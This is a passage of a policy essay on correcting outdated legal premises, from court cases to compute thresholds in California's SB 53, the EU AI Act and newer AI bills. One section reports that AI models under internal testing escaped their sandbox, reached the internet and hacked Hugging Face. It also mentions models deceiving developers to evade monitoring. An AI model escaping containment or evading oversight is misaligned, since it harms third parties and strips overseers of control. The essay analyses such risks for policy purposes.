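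The department then adopted a six-ounce limit. The horse association wanted a complete ban, arguing that even harmless chains encouraged trainers to use painful chemicals. It won at trial, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Yeutter* (1990), holding that the department could reasonably rely on the Auburn study and stricter inspections.

### Twenty-eight years without evidence

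The D.C. Circuit went furthest in a case about radio licences. When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC favoured those whose owners promised to manage the station themselves, because it had predicted in 1965 that such owners would be more sensitive to local needs. Susan Bechtel applied for a small FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, and planned to hire an experienced manager, so she got no credit under this policy. The licence went to a partnership, although Bechtel's signal would have reached 21% more people. A retired dentist with three homes and no radio experience led the partnership. He promised to move to Selbyville and work full time, and his three partners, friends for 25 years, promised not to discuss the station with him.

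In *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the FCC had undermined its own premise for favoring applicants who promised to manage their stations. Since 1981 the agency had disregarded investors who stayed out of management, and since 1982 it had let winners sell after one year instead of three. An applicant could therefore win by promising to manage a station that other people had paid for, then sell it a year later to an absentee owner. The court held that an agency that bases policy on predictions has a "correlative duty to evaluate its policies over time", and sent the case back to the FCC.

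The FCC reaffirmed the preference, and the D.C. Circuit's *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) struck it down. In 28 years the agency had gathered no evidence of any of the benefits it claimed. It also didn't know how long winners kept their promises. Its scoring formula only looked precise:

score = 10,000 × share owned × (hours a week / 40)²

When the FCC scored applicants, it squared the weekly hours an owner promised to work, though it had no data to justify this. A sole owner who promised 40 hours scored 10,000 points, while one who promised 37 scored 8,556. A lead of 1,250 points outweighed any amount of experience or local knowledge, so promising three more hours could defeat an applicant who had spent a lifetime in local radio.

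Four years earlier, Judge Williams had also written the same court's opinion accepting the FCC's predictions about ending the fairness doctrine. The agency had only just made that change, whereas by 1993 it had had nearly three decades to check its predictions about the preference for owners who managed their stations. A lawsuit can also expose a premise that was wrong from the start. The judges doubted that the preference had ever made sense, since most American companies don't require their owners to manage them.

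The ruling affected other licences. In *Mazo Radio Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit sent another award back because the agency had relied on the same preference. Congress replaced most of these contests with auctions in 1997.

The duty to evaluate has limits. The judges said the need to justify the preference was more pressing because it was a policy statement that had never gone through public comment. In a 2005 air pollution case, the D.C. Circuit quoted the duty but still deferred to the EPA's prediction "for now".

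### The European duty to revisit

European judges have stated a similar duty more directly but given outsiders less power to enforce it. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a German farming company challenged the compulsory killing of cattle from the same cohort as an animal with BSE, or mad cow disease. The Court of Justice upheld the EU rule, but added that when new information changes the view of a risk, or shows that milder measures would contain it, the EU's institutions must ensure the rules are amended. That duty falls especially on the Commission, which proposes legislation.

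The judges normally assess an EU law by what lawmakers could have known when they adopted it, and step in only if the lawmakers' assessment was clearly wrong. A law whose premise has since gone stale can therefore pass the usual test of validity even though lawmakers have a duty to revisit it. Private parties can seldom sue the institutions directly for failing to change a general law. They usually have to break the rule or contest an order, as the farm did, and persuade a national court to refer the question.

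### Calabresi's proposal

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed that judges update old statutes as they had long updated their own precedents, such as the old airspace doctrine, when circumstances changed. He observed that legislatures pass laws readily and seldom revisit them. Under his proposal, a judge would first ask whether a statute still fitted the surrounding law and whether today's legislature would still support it. If the answer to both was no, the judge could adapt the statute or set it aside, and legislators who disagreed would have to pass it again.

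Like a sunset clause, the proposal would reverse the default that keeps a stale statute in force. According to Salvador, it drew heavy criticism for the power it would give judges, and American courts never fully adopted it. He suggests its vague test of "fit" may be part of the reason.

Another difficulty with Calabresi's test is that it depends on a statute's political support, which judges have no good way to measure. New York legislators have kept the state's steering rule although they know its premise is false, so a judge who correctly found the premise false might well be wrong to conclude that the rule had lost its support.

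Calabresi became a federal appeals judge in 1994 and tried a narrower version of the idea in *Quill v. Vacco* (1996), a challenge to New York's old ban on assisting suicide. He would have struck down the ban but left legislators free to re-enact it if they gave current reasons for it. The Supreme Court upheld the ban the next year without taking up the idea.

### What lawsuits catch and miss

Judges have no stake in an old rule, and lawyers can test the evidence on both sides. But courts consider only the outdated assumptions that someone brings to them, and they work slowly.

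| Rule | Challenge began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington rent control | October 1922 | Sent back for fact-finding, April 1924 | 1½ years |
| Cable television signals | November 1974 | Repealed by the FCC, 1980 | About 6 years |
| Chains on show horses | Early 1982 | Limit tightened, February 1989 | About 7 years |
| Owner-managers in radio | 1989 | Struck down, December 1993 | At least 4 years |
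| Voting rights formula | April 2010 | Struck down, June 2013 | 3 years |

These landmark cases are poor evidence of how the average challenge fares, and ordinary petitions probably succeed less often. Only the horse case made a rule stricter. Judges can strike out a provision and leave the rest, but they cannot write its replacement. Since 2013, Congress has not passed a new formula for deciding which jurisdictions need federal approval to change their voting rules, so the approval requirement has applied almost nowhere.

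The people who brought the successful cases were also unusual. Geller had been the FCC's top lawyer, and Bechtel's husband was an experienced communications lawyer. Challengers in federal court must also show standing, a concrete injury that the court could remedy. This is simple for a company that a rule restricts and harder for people whom a weak rule fails to protect. Humane World for Animals' *Complaint for Declaratory and Statutory Relief* (2026), which challenges the Department of Agriculture's suspension of its 2024 horse rule, shows the effort involved. The animal protection group alleges that it has had to move staff from other work and hire a consultant, and individual plaintiffs describe giving up breeding businesses because they could not compete against sored horses.

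Lawsuits are more likely to expose a compute threshold for AI that covers too much than one that misses the strongest models, because plaintiffs need an injury to have standing. A developer whose weak model exceeds the threshold can point to the cost of compliance, while someone worried about a powerful model trained just below it has suffered no injury yet. And where a legislature wrote the number into a statute, as California's did, there is no agency rule to petition against.

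### Deference and deadlines since 2024

Two Supreme Court decisions from the summer of 2024 made old rules easier to attack. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In the 1990 horse case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's view that it had to ban only devices that cause soring directly, partly because that reading was reasonable. Today the court could accept that reading only if the judges thought it was the best one.

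*Loper Bright* leaves deference to agencies' factual findings in place, so it does little for challengers who argue that the facts have changed. It may also make stale premises harder to correct. Agencies often read old statutes to cover new technologies, and they can no longer rely on deference when they do. The justices also said that an interpretation deserves particular respect if it dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed consistent, which counts against an agency that changes its interpretation because the world has changed.

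In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The general time limit for suing the federal government is six years. The Supreme Court held that this period starts when a rule injures the challenger, so a new business can challenge a rule of any age. Justice Jackson warned in dissent of a flood of lawsuits.

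*Corner Post* helps newcomers argue that a rule was unlawful from the start, but a stale rule was usually lawful when the agency made it. Someone who thinks a rule has gone stale still does better to petition the agency, as Geller did, and challenge the refusal. *Corner Post* also left in place special deadlines that run from the date of an agency's order, such as the 60 days for challenging FCC rules. The Court weakened that deadline in 2025, when it held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of a statute, even if nobody challenged the reading in time. The case concerned a 1991 law on unwanted faxes, which the FCC had decided did not cover faxes received through an online service.

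## How AI oversight bodies can change their own rules

A delegated power to amend lets a minister, agency or commission change a specified part of a statute, such as an outdated compute threshold, without a new statute or a lawsuit. The European Union put such a power in its AI Act. California's legislators included one in two bills on advanced AI, but neither became law.

### From regulation to recommendation in California

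SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated that definition every year by regulation. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the regulations needed a board's approval before they could take effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", although the bill already provided for yearly updates. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, supports this objection.

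Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on research, historical cases and simulations, and included several pages on the difficulty of defining a frontier model. SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put the report into law.

In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a draft that let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer." Until 2027 the law would cover anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. After that the Attorney General would set the definition by regulation and reconsider it every year. If the Attorney General adopted no regulation, the original definition would stay in force. The Attorney General could not add poorer developers or developers well behind the frontier, however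 dangerous they seemed, and instead had to send the legislature a proposal.

By September the bill no longer included that power. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists its removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. In place of the regulations, the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computer projects, would send the legislature recommendations once a year. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the requirement for outside audits from 2030 was dropped.

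There was a reasonable case for taking the power away from the Attorney General. His office enforces SB 53, so he would have been deciding whom he could prosecute. In November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the testing of its models. Under the July draft, his office would have been revising a definition that covers OpenAI while suing the company. The Department of Technology has no such conflict, but it also has no power to make changes.

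Another amendment may have mattered more. Under the July draft, a developer that had trained even one model above the threshold had duties for all its general-purpose models, though its safety plan could leave out those that posed no material catastrophic risk. The September text excluded every model below the threshold. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, the July wording would have covered the 2026 Claude models that now fall outside the law. A threshold for companies goes stale more slowly than a threshold for models, because a company avoids it only by keeping every model below it.

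### What the yearly report covers

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need changing to fit the models and companies now at the frontier. The State of California's register entry for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, already lists due dates up to 2039.

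The department must weigh the same factors that the Attorney General would have weighed. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere, and adopt a federal definition if that is consistent with the law's purposes. It must also consult outsiders and prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and others can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for others to verify. Since revenue and test results have the drawbacks described earlier, a department that followed these factors closely would probably keep some form of compute threshold.

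The evidence for the department's report is likely to be out of date. The department guaranteed review only for input submitted through its online form before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed its compute figures on 4 December, 28 days before the report was due. The department can still consider both, because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments". But it also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information through the form. Developers treat training compute as a trade secret, so this rule excluded the figures that would have shown whether the threshold still worked.

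If the department recommends a lower number, the legislature still has to pass a bill. A new California law normally takes effect the following January, and a faster start needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore usually take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the form closed. At the central estimate given earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, so an ability that took 10^26 operations when the form closed would take about 6 × 10^24 by then. Even at the lowest estimate, a 1.9-fold fall each year, it would take about 3.6 × 10^25.

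### An incident outside the definitions

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law, and that the public learned of OpenAI's incident because the company revealed it.

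Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the compute threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is another obstacle. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also counted financial or property damage, as well as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even if nobody was hurt. The September amendments removed both. A break-in at a website rarely injures anyone, so lowering the threshold alone would probably not have made such a break-in reportable. The law also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception materially raises the risk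 of a catastrophe.

The Department of Technology's yearly report cannot lead to a better definition of "critical safety incident" because it covers only three other definitions. SB 53 does not make any official responsible for recommending one.

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face hack. But it might not cover a model that shut down a power station without reading a confidential file, so the change could leave a similar gap in the law for a different kind of incident.

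### The November 2026 report and the bill that followed

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up stronger safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

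Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the main proposals for AI oversight. Developers would report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license independent auditors and could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system.

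Neither this article nor the governor's office lists a new compute threshold among its main recommendations. But *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If legislators apply those standards to every company, the compute threshold will matter much less, and they will have to answer the complaint that startups would bear rules meant for the largest developers. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. That would shift the state's attention from the size of a single training run to what a company does with all its computers.

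California legislators received a bill along these lines on 7 December, the first day of the new session. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Attorney General Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to self-improving AI. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving developers. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls the limits "speed limits".

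The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, using monthly reports from the developers that independent evaluators had verified. It could act much faster than under the power legislators removed from SB 53. The office will need that speed because a fixed share of a company's computers will do more research as the AI running on them improves. For comparison, the central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.6 each quarter, so a compute threshold that officials revised quarterly would never be far out of date.

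### The European Union's mixture of powers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, the use their provider specified. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. This assumed that every system has a purpose its provider can name. But a general-purpose model can do both tasks, and its developer may never learn which one a customer wants.

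The Council's presidency proposed wording on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament added duties for such models to its position in June 2023, and the final deal that December included a separate chapter on them, with the 10^25 threshold. Because the premise had failed before the law was finished, lawmakers could correct it without a separate amending act.

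The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act already let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, but only within areas that the list covered. That power would not have fixed the draft's mistake, which was to rely on intended uses. Drafters can delegate the updating of a number or a list only if they have noticed that it may go out of date, so delegation cannot correct an assumption they do not know they are making.

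The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new number and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months or extend that period by another three. If drafting took three months and nobody asked for extra time, the change would take about six months, during which the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.4 at the central estimate. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

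The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold, based on the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. If a company trained one of the strongest models in the world with 5 × 10^24 operations, the panel could raise an alert, and the Commission could then impose the duties that apply above 10^25. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months. A company above the threshold can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The European threshold is therefore only a presumption, and a mistake in it does less harm than one in California, where the law does not cover models below the threshold. But the Commission has to designate models one at a time, and the experts first have to know that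 a model deserves attention.

The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs amending, but only Parliament and the Council can change it. This is why the 2026 ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent needed a full amending regulation.

The same regulation postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The original dates were based on the assumption that technical standards would be ready, but they were not. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and lawmakers finished it in under nine months, before the August 2026 deadline. They had an unusually strong incentive, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards they needed. The first reports from the Act's general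 evaluations are not due until August 2028 and August 2029, and then every four years.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have since passed laws broadly similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and defends this as the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

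Similar state laws make compliance simpler, but they also spread outdated assumptions. New York uses California's figure of 10^26, but a recommendation from California's Department of Technology has no force there, so each state must correct the number itself. With a federal definition, a single correction could be enough. A federal definition could also make matters worse, because California's department must follow one that fits the state law's purposes, even if Congress sets a number that soon goes out of date.

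The federal bills of 2026 mostly do not address the threshold. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department would be an obvious place to put the power to amend the rules.

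Representative Ro Khanna plans a different kind of bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Tying the ban to an event avoids guessing at a date, but someone must then decide when the safeguards are good enough, and companies would press for an early decision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe two more proposals: a SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from self-improvement. They think states are more likely than Congress to act quickly. They also report that some people expect AI to start training its own successors as early as summer 2027. If those people are right, an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect too late.

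### Quick powers and slow ones

The table compares who can change what in California and the EU.

| What can change | Who changes it | Evidence | Speed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Thresholds elsewhere, outside views | Yearly | A board had to approve |
| Developers covered, SB 53 draft of July 2025 | Attorney General | Five listed factors | Yearly | Could not add poorer or lagging developers |
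| Scope of SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | Department of Technology's yearly report | About a year, less with a two-thirds vote | Ordinary lawmaking |
| A developer's own risk thresholds under SB 53 | The developer | Its own assessments | At any time | Must publish its reasons within 30 days |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | State of the art in algorithms and hardware | About six months | Parliament or Council can block it |
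| EU duties for one model | European Commission | Size, tests, users, expert alerts | No fixed period | Developer can seek reassessment |
| EU list of banned practices | Parliament and Council | Commission's yearly assessment | Under nine months in 2026 | Ordinary lawmaking |
| Limits on self-improvement, California bill of December 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Monthly reports, verified by outsiders | Quarterly | Would apply only to leading developers |

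The quickest power to change AI rules that California has enacted belongs to the regulated companies. Under SB 53, large developers set their own thresholds for which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk, and they must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can revise the thresholds at any time if they publish the new version and a justification. Because companies know their models best, this keeps the thresholds current with the technology. It also lets a company loosen a threshold just before one of its models reaches it, and the company may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

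A power to change rules quickly lets lobbyists persuade one office instead of a whole legislature. The European Commission accepted in 2023 that its assumption about plug-in hybrids was wrong, then proposed in November 2026 to postpone half of the correction. British ministers used an order to raise the parties' spending limit in 2023, although the Electoral Commission saw no evidence for the change. In both cases, officials could have used the power to correct a rule but used it to loosen the rule instead. Slow procedures don't keep lobbyists out either. Opponents of SB 53 won a long list of concessions from the legislature in less than two months.

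Frequent changes also make planning hard. A developer might start a training run in January under one threshold and release the model in June under another. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying each new number only to training runs that begin after it is announced. They can also limit overreach by an agency by setting a range in the statute. The agency might be allowed to move a threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 if it published its evidence, while lawmakers would have to vote on any number outside that range. The range would also need a review date, because better algorithms would make it stale too.

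When an oversight body can change its rules only slowly, a known error stays in force, and how much this matters depends on whether the threshold is too low or too high. If California's threshold is too low, a small developer has to report critical incidents and publish a short report on its model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the threshold is too high, one of the strongest models in the world may face no duties. With duties this light, an agency unsure of the right number should choose a lower one. The argument for a lower threshold is weaker in Europe, where every provider above the threshold has to test its models and reduce the risks.

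### What the regulator can see

Suppose California had kept the July 2025 draft, and the Attorney General had spent the summer of 2026 deciding whether to change the threshold. Outside estimates put some Claude models comfortably above 10^26, so he could reasonably have kept that threshold and then learned in December that some of the strongest models were below it. The power to change the rule quickly would not have helped him, because the companies held the information he needed.

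SB 53 requires little disclosure of that information. Developers must publish a report with each new model, but it does not have to include training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies. Developers below the threshold file nothing. The EU has a better rule, which requires providers of general-purpose models to keep records that include training compute and to give them to the AI Office on request. The Commission treats 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the AI Office can ask about models far below the 10^25 threshold. Many open-source models are exempt, however.

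*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents California's SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and checks what they say. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports. The same few people have much of the necessary knowledge. For example, one of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic.

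Outside testing can show whether a proxy still works, but only if evaluators test models both above and below the threshold. Suppose that companies release 20 strong models in a year, 8 above the threshold and 12 below it, and that 6 of the 20 can carry out serious cyberattacks, 2 above the threshold and 4 below. If evaluators test only the 8 covered models, they will find 2 dangerous ones, both already regulated, and the threshold will look sound even though it misses two-thirds of the dangerous models.

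California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and to accredit independent evaluators, but Moses points out that neither requires developers to be audited. The November report proposes making outside oversight compulsory. It also suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". An evaluator that depends on a company for access is poorly placed to report that the law should cover the company's weaker-looking models.

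Incident reports provide evidence from real use, and people outside the regulated companies can file them. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so the victim of a hack could report a model that its developer had no duty to mention. But the California Legislature exempted developers' incident reports from public records requests. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents researchers from using the reports to argue that a definition is out of date. The legislature receives a yearly summary with the names removed, which will reveal little if there are few incidents. The first summary is due from 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the Department of Technology's recommendations, so the department may have to write its recommendations without seeing the summary.

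Employees are the other source of information. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, leaving out contractors. Older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but a stale threshold can let a company build a dangerous model legally, so that law may not protect an employee who reports the model.

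SB 53 protects reports of dangers that are not violations, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk from a "frontier model". An employee who warned the state about a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, below the law's compute threshold, might therefore have no protection. The November report would extend protection to contractors and former employees, but to cover such cases legislators would also need to drop the link to the threshold. They could also require every developer above a much lower figure, such as 10^24 operations, to tell the state in confidence how much compute each model took. The state would then have the numbers it needs to judge its threshold.
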